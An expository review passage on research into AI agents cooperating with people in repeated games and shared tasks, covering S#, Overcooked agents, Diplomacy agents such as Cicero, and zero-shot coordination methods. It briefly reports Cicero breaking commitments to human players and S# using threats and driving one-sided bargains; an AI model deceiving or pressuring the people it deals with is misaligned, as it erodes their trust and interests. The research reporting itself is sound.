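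The contest's measures reward payoffs, so a high rank doesn't necessarily show that an algorithm is good at cooperating. S++ earned its payoffs differently with different partners. In Chicken, it eventually settled on a fair deal with a copy of itself. With Bully, which insists on the outcome that favours itself, S++ learned to give way. With one of the model-based learners, S++ stood firm until the learner accepted the worse share, which a person might refuse to do.

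The rankings also depend on which 25 algorithms took part, and S++ was Crandall's own design. But S++ led so consistently that swapping a few entrants probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

### People play without speech

In the first user study, the researchers paired people with each other, with S++ and with the model-based learner that serves as one of its experts. Each pair played four games of just over 50 rounds and couldn't send messages. Copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other, but S++ and people reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds.

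People playing each other also failed to cooperate consistently, because these games are hard for any two players who can't talk. Crandall and colleagues said in their preprint that S++ cooperated with people about as often as people did with each other, so the low figure doesn't show that S++ was a worse partner than a human stranger.

S++ had outranked 24 rival programs in almost every test, but when it played with people, the pair missed the cooperative outcome most of the time. The contest between programs was a poor guide to how well S++ would cooperate with people.

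### What speech added

In three user studies, 220 people played 472 games. The last study tested S# with 66 volunteers in Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players used a computer interface that hid who their partner was, and in some conditions they could send messages before each round.

The three games call for different kinds of cooperation. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same group, gives payoffs for games with these names. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the 0-1-3-5 game with every payoff multiplied by 20, so each player has to resist the temptation to defect. In its Chicken, each player gets 84 if both give way, but if only one does, that player gets 33 and the other gets 100. In its Alternator Game, each player has three moves, and repeating the best outcome that pays both equally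 earns them only 40 each. They can average 70 each by taking turns getting the larger share of a 100–40 split, but they have to agree on who goes first.

Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair, and both reached two consecutive rounds of cooperation sooner. S# therefore benefited about as much from messages as people did, which is the main evidence for the claim that it rivals human cooperation.

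A doubled rate of mutual cooperation can still be modest. For example, if the rate without messages had been 30%, doubling it to 60% would still leave 40% of rounds without mutual cooperation.

The human benchmark was also lower than it might have been, because Crandall and colleagues restricted people to the same 19 messages that S# could send. Two people playing each other couldn't explain a plan in their own words, ask a question or make a joke. S# matched people under this restriction, which is a fair way to isolate strategy from eloquence, but the result is weaker evidence of how S# would compare with two people holding an ordinary conversation.

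S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages from the phrasebook than people did, and people sent more praise. Even so, participants gave S# and human partners similar ratings for intelligence, for how clear their intentions were and for how useful the communication was. Many couldn't tell whether they were playing with S# or a person, and there was no significant difference in how often participants judged each to be human.

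GovCIO Media's *No Lie* overstated this result by reporting it as passing Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. An interrogator in Turing's game can ask anything, but these participants compared two partners who could only pick from a short list of stock phrases, which may well make a person sound like a machine.

The samples were also small. The analysis of how quickly players reached cooperation used 36 pairings for each type of pair that included a person, an average of 12 per game. A study this small can miss a moderate difference, so finding no significant difference between S# and people is not good evidence that they were equal.

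### The Block Game

The researchers also tried the Block Game, in which the players divide nine blocks between them. A valid set of three is worth the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. The players can choose a simple split that gives each of them 18 points, or let one player take all the squares, which gives that player 40 points and the other 10. If they take turns getting the squares, each averages 25 points.

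In this game people played with an early version of S# that could talk but ignored what its partner said. Talking substantially raised its payoffs with people, much as it did for people playing each other. Since the algorithm made only general proposals here, the result suggests people can fill in the details of a vague plan, at least when there is a fairly obvious way to share.

### Why two copies of S# did best

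Two copies of S# cooperated far more consistently than pairs that included a person. Even without messages, the two copies cooperated about as often as people did with messages.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it had been going well for several rounds, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. S# rarely did so, because its learning rule keeps it loyal to an expert that is doing well. A sizable number of people also broke promises made in their messages. GovCIO Media quoted Crandall as saying that "about half of the humans lied at some point" and that S# is "programmed to not lie", so its honesty came from its designers rather than from the learning rule.

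The researchers then estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as two copies of S# if everyone had been loyal and honest in the way that S# is. However, the estimate is for games that nobody played, and it relies on the assumption that without the broken promises and desertions, the players would have done everything else exactly as before.

That assumption is doubtful in a repeated game, where each player responds to the other. People who found that their partner kept promises might have cooperated sooner, in which case the estimate is too low. But some people probably made promises because they didn't intend to keep them. If they had been bound by their word, they might have promised less, leaving the pair with fewer agreements to honour. Crandall and colleagues wrote in the preprint that honest and loyal people "would have" done nearly as well as S#, but changed this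 to the more careful "could have" in the published paper. To find out, researchers would need an experiment that holds people to their promises.

### Which kind of talk mattered

S# mixed plans, threats, praise and insults, so the 2018 paper couldn't show which of these helped. Oudah and colleagues examined them separately in two further studies.

In the first of these, 96 people at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi each played four games of 50 rounds. Half of them played with S#. The rest played with EEE#, which has the same experts but usually follows the one with the best estimated payoff and occasionally picks one at random. The researchers gave each algorithm four styles of speech:

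- **Carnegie** followed the advice of Dale Carnegie, who wrote *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. It thanked its partners and called a defection "totally understandable".
- **Spock** stated plans and punishments without emotion.
- **Biff** blamed and belittled, with phrases such as "selfish traitor!"
- **Thumper** listened to proposals but never spoke.

This time participants could say whatever they liked, as long as they didn't reveal their own identity or try to find out their partner's.

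Silent agents got the least cooperation from people and earned the least money. Agents that used Biff's rude style did clearly better on both counts. With S#, however, both styles did poorly when participants rated their partner's character and said whether they would play with it again. Carnegie and Spock did well on every measure, and the researchers found essentially no difference between them. So an agent apparently doesn't need to be charming, but it shouldn't be insulting. The hostile messages in the original S# probably weren't what made it effective.

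S# also earned more than EEE# in all three speaking styles. After a partner exploited it, S# retaliated immediately 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. People could often get away with exploiting EEE#, and they earned more money playing with it than with S#. Even so, they rated S# as highly as EEE# when both used the Carnegie or Spock style, so they didn't seem to mind firmness from a civil partner.

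In the second study, with 48 people at Brigham Young University, the researchers compared the full Carnegie version of S# with three versions that could neither propose nor understand plans. The full version beat all three on every measure. The polite version that couldn't discuss plans did no better than the silent one, as far as the researchers could detect.

Most of the benefit of speech came from being able to say "let's both do this" and to recognise such an offer, while courtesy alone did little. The study didn't separate the effect of speaking from that of listening, because the weaker versions had lost both abilities. Neither study included a group of people playing each other, so the results show which version of S# works best but not whether it matches a human partner.

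### When people and S# want different deals

Talk may matter so much partly because S# is a difficult partner without it. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) investigated why in another study from Crandall's group, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, using a 15-round version of the block game played for real money.

The players had two main ways to cooperate. In what the researchers called aloof cooperation, both players collect a moderately valuable set in every round. In efficient cooperation, they take turns getting the squares. This earns them more on average but is riskier, because the player who gives up the squares in one round has to trust the partner to do the same in the next.

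Ten pairs of people played without any communication. They cooperated in most rounds, but always in the aloof way, and no pair took turns with the squares. Another ten pairs could talk freely, and many found the efficient solution, often from the first round. One pair settled its differences only after a player threatened to retaliate and then did, which left both players without a valid set that round.

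Copies of S#, by contrast, often reached efficient cooperation without talking and almost never chose the aloof kind. Aloof cooperation yields less than the initial aspiration level, so S# doesn't consider it until that level has fallen. People weigh risk and fairness as well as payoff, and without reassurance they start with the safe deal that S# initially rules out.

The two approaches clashed when 45 people played with a robot running S#. When the robot gave no signals, the pairs cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and both players lost money in many rounds. Only three of the 12 people in this condition took turns with the robot for at least two consecutive rounds. The cooperation rate was more than twice as high in every condition where the robot signalled, including the one where it expressed only feelings and awareness of its surroundings, without announcing any strategy. That result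 is a little at odds with the finding that courtesy without plans achieves nothing.

The main problem in this game seems to have been the strategy rather than people's attitudes to robots. Whiting and colleagues tested this by having ten more people play silently with a human confederate who secretly followed the instructions of S#. The results looked much like those with the silent robot. These pairs fought significantly more than pairs of ordinary people, and participants earned only about half as much. Overall cooperation was also lower, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.087), which is unsurprising with ten pairs on each side.

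This result differs from the first user study, in which S++ without speech did about as well with people as people did with each other. But silent human pairs also did badly in those games. The block game has a safe, fair option that people can find without talking, and S# was slow to take it.

S# was also a hard bargainer when it could speak. In the 22 games where the robot stated its strategy, it proposed in 12 of them that it should always get the squares. People made the equivalent demand in four. Average earnings per round came out as follows:

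| Pair | Person earned | Partner earned |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, no communication | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Two people talking freely | $1.08 | $1.08 |
| Person and robot, robot doesn't state its strategy | $0.46 | $0.76 |
| Person and robot, robot states its strategy | $0.76 | $1.04 |

People therefore earned about 30% less with the talking robot than with a person they could talk to, while the robot did nearly as well as a human player would. The comparison isn't exact, since people could speak to the robot only in set phrases. But the robot's higher rate of cooperation did not lead to an equal split of the gains. This may be welcome to someone who wants an agent to bargain on their behalf, but less so to the person it bargains with.

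### How far the results extend

The 2018 experiments with people covered five games, which Crandall and colleagues say they chose to represent different classes in a standard classification of games. They say that this, together with S#'s good performance with other algorithms in every class of two-player, two-action game, "gives us some confidence" that the results will generalise.

The choice of games is a reasonable defence, and the follow-up by Oudah and colleagues added another game, Endless, with broadly consistent results. The record with other algorithms is much weaker support, because S++ had the same record and still failed to cooperate consistently with people. Whiting and colleagues also found serious problems in one of the original games when S# played without sending messages.

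Each of these games had two players, who could see each other's moves and payoffs and faced the same situation in every round. The researchers say future work should lift these restrictions, each of which affects how S# works. In a group, defecting to punish one member also hurts those who cooperated. If moves are hidden, S# may not be able to tell a cheat from an unlucky partner, and could punish a partner who was only unlucky. If the payoffs change from round to round, the deals it worked out before the game may no longer be good.

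Except in the robot experiments, the participants also didn't know whether they were playing with a machine. Knowing this can change how people behave.

Crandall and his collaborators ran the follow-up studies of S#, so an independent replication would be valuable. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) provides some separate evidence, although it didn't test S#. In its online experiments, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with learning algorithms, some of which mimicked people and some of which maximised profit. How much people cooperated depended on the type of opponent and its strategy. A theoretical threshold for cooperation also predicted people's behaviour better when the opponent was a profit-maximising algorithm. An agent's success in one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore not carry over to another with different payoffs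 or a different chance of another round.

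## The case for learning from human play

Crandall and colleagues gave S# a general bargaining method but no information about how people play, which handicapped it in the block game. Other researchers think an agent should learn people's habits from records of human play.

### Why practice with machines is not enough

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two tiny games in which the agent moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the agent goes right because that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left, expecting the person to choose the outcome worth 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result available.

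A competent partner can cause the same trouble by following a different convention, as in the corridor. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power wouldn't solve this, because a complex game may allow any number of conventions and people use only a few of them. In their clearest example, two agents that develop a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. An agent that knows only the rules of a game can't work out which conventions people have adopted.

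### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which many later studies have used as a benchmark. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The researchers designed five kitchens. Some are so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in one, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

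The researchers recorded people playing with each other and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They then used behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict what a person would do in each recorded situation. The clone gives a probability to each of the six actions and can play by drawing an action according to those probabilities. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into the other cook, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in one place.

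A reinforcement learner then practised with a clone as its partner. In most kitchens it started with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because a learner that began with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the work. The researchers compared this human-aware agent with one trained purely by self-play and one trained in a small population of other learners. They first tested the agents with a second clone, built from games not used for the first. The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own kind but far worse with this clone. The human-aware agent did much better with it than they did.

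Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it scored higher with people than people did with each other.

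The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out the other agents' habits and adjusted to them, which a clone can't do. The main analysis also excludes games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for measuring coordination, but outside an experiment some people will also test a machine to see what it does.

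The researchers' informal observations fit the argument about conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained with machines usually acted as if traffic would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter route when fetching a soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the other.

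### Diplomacy and the penalty for unusual play

The board game Diplomacy can show whether human data help when partners may betray each other, which Overcooked can't because it is a common-interest task. Seven players, each representing a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. Everyone reveals their moves at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but a player who never cooperates will rarely get far. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

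The agent DORA learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a purely competitive two-player version, but played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone except copies of itself. Starting from human play and then switching to self-play doesn't fully solve the problem. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then let it practise against itself. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, this practice made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. Their own unrestrained learners also drifted from human play as training went on.

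They therefore kept a penalty in place throughout training, an approach known as human-regularised reinforcement learning. Player *i* maximises

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here *u* is the ordinary expected reward, π<sub>i</sub> is the player's own policy, π<sub>−i</sub> stands for everyone else's, and τ<sub>i</sub> is a clone of human play. The last term measures how far the player's policy departs from the clone's:

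$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes very large if the player often makes moves that people almost never make. The weight λ sets how much this matters. At λ = 0 the player simply maximises reward, and at a very high λ it copies people. In between, if *Q*(*a*) is the estimated value of a move, the best policy is

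$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose that people make the usual move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and that the unusual move is worth 0.02 more:

| λ | Chance that the player makes the unusual move |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

If the two moves were worth the same, the player would make the unusual one 10% of the time at any positive λ. The penalty therefore has the most influence where the reward doesn't favour either move, as with a pure convention such as which side of a corridor to use. Where human habits reduce the reward, a player with a low λ departs from them.

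Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. During planning, Diplodocus models each player with a λ drawn at random from a range, so some follow human habits closely and others play more for reward. It chooses its own moves with a λ at the bottom of that range, except on the first turn. This is meant to help it play well with fairly human-like partners without copying their mistakes.

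The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent, but not which one.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank by rating, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Reward with a human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Reward with a human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to a clone | 23% | 6 |
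| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

An equal share among seven players would be about 14%, so the self-play agent did no better than an average participant. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points are small enough to distinguish Diplodocus's score from DORA's but not from BRBot's. BRBot used roughly the approach that Carroll and colleagues took in Overcooked. But in a larger contest between programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%.

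A high score doesn't show that an agent was a good ally, but the judgments of three expert players provide a little evidence. They reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each named one of the Diplodocus agents as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### How cooperative was Cicero?

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined strategic planning of this kind with a language model, so it could negotiate in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether this success came from negotiating or from choosing good moves.

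In each of 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20 of the games. The copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade each other, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people.

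Cicero seems to have kept its word somewhat better than people did. An automatic check found broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these differences are uncertain. People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other (14.4% of messages against 7.1%). They also lied to it more, marking about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. They knew that machines were playing, which may have affected their suspicion and their honesty.

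In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, letting some of them exchange messages barely changed how many supply centres they won, although talk had made a large difference with S#. Cicero's human data and planning made it a very strong player, but people rarely changed their plans at its suggestion.

### Partners with their own preferences and weaknesses

Penalising an agent for departing from typical human play accounts for people's habits but not the reasons behind them. Two further approaches are attempts to model why people depart from the best strategy.

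Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, consider a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Agents trained to get the highest score all learn to make onion soup. If a person prefers tomatoes and starts filling a pot with them, such an agent adds onions and spoils the soup.

Their solution is to train the agent with partners who have a hidden reward of their own. This reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

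$$R_w = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_m\phi_m$$

Each φ records an event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each *w* is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. A high weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions produces the awkward partner in the example. The researchers draw many sets of weights at random, train a partner for each, and discard partners that behave alike. The final agent trains with the remaining partners and has to infer each one's goal from its moves. Human participants in a study rated this agent as more helpful than the agents it was compared with.

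The method needs no recorded human play, but a designer must list the events that people might care about. Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any human strategy, as long as the person doesn't adapt. But the proof allows any reward, and a short list of events covers far fewer. For instance, the list would miss a preference for keeping out of the other cook's way unless the designer had thought to include it.

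A person's preferences can also conflict over time. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies a "centaur", a person and a machine that act together as one decision-maker. In the paper's Food Truck example, someone wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. They expect to resist, give in when they get close, and regret it afterwards.

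Hyperbolic discounting describes this change of preference by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + γ*t*, where *t* is the delay. Suppose γ is 1, the doughnut is worth 5, the vegan meal is worth 10, and the restaurant is three steps beyond the shop. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 5/6 = 0.83 and the meal 10/9 = 1.11, so the person prefers the meal. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal only 10/4 = 2.5, so the person prefers the doughnut. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage per step would never reverse its preference, so it would drive the person past the shop to the restaurant.

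The person can override the machine's choice at any step, but doing so takes some effort. In the researchers' model, the person overrides action *a* when

$$V - Q(a) > c$$

*V* is the value of what the person currently thinks is the best action, *Q*(*a*) is the value they give to the machine's choice, and *c* is how much they dislike overriding the machine. At the shop door, the difference between *V* and *Q*(*a*) is large, and the person overrides the machine. Earlier, they still prefer the vegan meal, so a detour adds only two steps, and they may allow it. The machine therefore has to learn how the person discounts the future and how much they dislike intervening, and then take the detour early enough. Çelikok and colleagues showed that a machine could infer such limits and steer people toward better decisions, but the people were simulated. The model also assumes that the machine should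 serve the preference for vegan food over the one for doughnuts, and a real user might disagree.

### An assistant that learned from five people

More recently, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a similar kind of inference with real people. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Both receive the same reward, but only the person can see the plan of the house, a setup researchers call an assistance game. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. The assistant predicts the plan and the person's next actions from what the person has done so far, then searches for the most useful way to help.

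To train it, the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models by how much of a house each could build alone:

| Builder | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, no human data | 79% | 99% |
| Clone | 9% | 41% |
| Clone combined with planning | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% |

The reward maximiser worked far faster than people and predicted their next actions poorly. The clone predicted individual actions well but progressed more slowly than people, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Combining the clone with planning, in an earlier form of the method behind Diplodocus, gave the most realistic pace and generally produced the best assistants.

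Each participant built the same house several times: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. With the new assistant's help, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. When a participant removed one or two blocks that the assistant had misplaced, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks itself. Because the participant and the assistant always shared the same goal, the test doesn't show how such an assistant would bargain.

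### Objections and replies

**Human data are scarce.** Diplomacy has a large archive of games, but most tasks people might want help with do not. Laidlaw and colleagues' result is the best reply to this objection, since 18 sessions were enough when planning could supply the skill the clone lacked. That result may not carry over to games with more elaborate conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a test of this using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They released 3,079 human games for training and withheld nearly 148,000, which they used to build human-like test partners. The methods they tried, including a language model, had significant difficulty playing well with these partners. The partners are themselves programs, so a good score would still need to be confirmed with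 people.

The clones of human players used in Overcooked played the same way however their partner behaved over time, so an agent trained with them couldn't learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt. This matters more in a mixed-motive game. If people in the recordings sometimes forgave a defection, an agent trained to find the best reply to their clone would learn to exploit that forgiveness, but real people would probably stop forgiving. Newer models partly address this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues' clone and the Hanabi partners take the history of the game into account, and Diplodocus plans on the assumption that other players also respond to rewards. But a model that reacts within one game may not capture how people learn over many games.

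**A model of one group may fail with another.** Carroll and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit both the people whose play they cloned and the people who tested the agents. The games used to build the Hanabi partners all come from one website, whose players share a set of written conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues rightly reply that these players combine the conventions in many ways, but that doesn't help an agent play with someone who has never read them. Carroll and colleagues suggested building several human models and choosing among them during play. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) pursues a related idea, a clone that can be steered toward different styles of play. It describes one Overcooked cook, for example, as putting speed ahead of precision. A stronger reply would require training an agent on one community's play and testing it with members of another.

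Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for the agent's improvement. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that practises with one meets a wider range of situations. This variety might have helped the agent whether or not the clone resembled a person. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent had also met several partners and still did badly with people. But that population had only three members, all trained to get the highest score, so it was a weak test of whether variety helps.

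## The case for training with varied simulated partners

Since Carroll and colleagues tested their population of three, several groups have trained agents with far more varied partners and no human data. These groups aim for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works well with a partner it did not train with, without time to adapt first.

Proponents argue that an agent doesn't need to know which conventions people follow if it can cope with any workable one. For example, an agent that has practised passing simulated partners in a corridor, some who keep left and others who keep right, must learn to watch where its partner is going. It can then get past either kind of person without having trained with people. Simulated partners are also cheap, and they don't tie the agent to one group's habits.

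### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried this in Overcooked with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. A new partner may follow a different convention or may be less skilled, so they built a pool of partners that varied in both respects:

1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differed only in their random seed, which fixes their arbitrary starting settings, but this can be enough to lead them to different conventions.
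2. They kept three versions of each agent: the untrained one, the fully trained one, and one from the point in training where it earned about half its final reward.
3. They froze all 96 versions so that none could learn any more, and trained one new agent with partners drawn from this pool at random.

Because the partners are frozen, they can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them.

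The weaker versions turned out to be essential. Here is the average number of soups delivered per game when the researchers tested the agent with partners it hadn't met:

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The size of the pool mattered less. Paired with the clone of human play, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with four self-play agents in their three versions, 10.6 with 32 agents and 10.8 with 128. So training with four agents at mixed levels of skill worked better than training with 32 experts.

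The researchers then recruited 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each. The partners included Fictitious Co-Play agents, self-play agents, agents from a population of 32 that had learned together, and agents trained with a clone of human play. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other partner (p < 0.001 in each comparison). After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over each alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with a human clone was barely significant (p = 0.047).

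The Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots, unlike the self-play agent that Carroll and colleagues had watched. It used its preferred pot only 55.5% of the time, about as often as people used theirs.

These results largely resolve the doubt about the population of three. The agent trained with a population of 32 did better with people than the self-play agent did, and delivered about as many soups as the agent trained on human play. But that last agent was a fairly weak comparison, because the researchers built its clone from only half of the five games they had recorded in each kitchen and kept the other half to build the test partner. It might have done better with more human data.

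The agents in the pool also all learned from the same reward, so they pursue the same goal in different ways. Changing the random seed can't vary the goal. Yu and colleagues used a Fictitious Co-Play agent as their example of a cook that spoils its partner's tomato soup.

### Making partners differ on purpose

Training partners from different random seeds leaves it to chance whether they learn different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) uses a method called CoMeDi, which rewards partners for scoring badly with one another so that each learns its own convention. The method also includes a safeguard against partners that sabotage the game. In a study with people, participants averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and did better with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045).

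Sarkar and colleagues also found that people follow several conventions. The convention learned through ordinary self-play worked well in only half the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get different partners by putting obstacles in their way. During training they pick a state of the game and make it costly for the partner:

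$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \quad \text{if the next state is blocked}$$

*R* is the ordinary reward and α is the size of the penalty. In the corridor, blocking a spot on the left would produce a partner that keeps right. In practice, the researchers used a smoother penalty that grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. The partner still has to finish the task, so it learns a sensible detour instead of random behaviour. The main agent plays half its games with such partners, without being told which state is blocked, and half with copies of itself.

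Some states shouldn't be blocked, because a cook who can't pick up a plate is no use to anyone. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the partner's expected score, Δ*V*, and chooses states with probability

$$P \propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V}$$

β starts at 0, when all states are equally likely, and rises to 1 during training. By then, a state in which the partner loses 2 points comes up about one-seventh as often as one in which the partner loses none.

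Kang and colleagues tested this in Overcooked and in a game where four agents must spread out to four different goals. They compared how agents scored with copies of themselves and with agents from separate runs of the same training method, a test known as cross-play:

| Training | Four goals: copies | Four goals: cross-play | Coordination Ring: copies | Coordination Ring: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
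| Self-play | 990 | 77 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 | 159 | 166 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 333 | 316 |

Four agents can divide four goals in 24 ways. The Fictitious Co-Play pool in this test came from ten seeds, so its fully trained agents could represent at most ten of them. That probably explains much of its low score, and it shows how quickly the number of conventions can exceed the number of partners in a pool. In Coordination Ring, the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, the two cooks have to agree on a direction.

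Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens. They didn't know which method had produced which partner. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivered soup, and the best ratings for teamwork. The researchers helped it somewhat by training it in the kitchens where they tested it and tuning its penalty settings separately for each one.

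### Practising in many kitchens

To be useful, a household robot must be able to cooperate in kitchens where it has not trained. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in a new kitchen each time.

Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why varying the environment can help an agent cooperate with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair trained by self-play can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when red meets a blue agent that also goes up. Fictitious Co-Play can teach the better rule "go up if the other goes down", but this rule is useless once the squares are somewhere else. If the squares and starting positions change in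 every game, no fixed route works. Looking at where the squares are and where the partner is heading works in every game, and it also works with a stranger.

Agents trained with varied simulated partners scored 0.931 when tested with partners from separate training runs in a layout the agents hadn't seen. A perfectly responsive agent would score 0.955.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> solvable kitchens, and kept the five standard kitchens out of training. They also tested agents in 100 other new kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, scored zero in all 100. They seem to have learned sequences such as "go to the third cell from the left and interact" rather than how to cook and deliver soup.

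Eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent, which had never seen either kitchen, significantly outscored Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in those kitchens. E3T adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. But people rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T and collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general habit of getting out of people's way, even if this lowered the score somewhat.

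### New partners in new places

Practice in many environments does not always remove the need for varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which two agents forage on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both go to the same goal and stay there. The researchers held back some goal positions and some partners for testing.

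Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment training worked with new positions but did worse with new partners, because separately trained agents still formed different conventions. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play, the researchers' own method.

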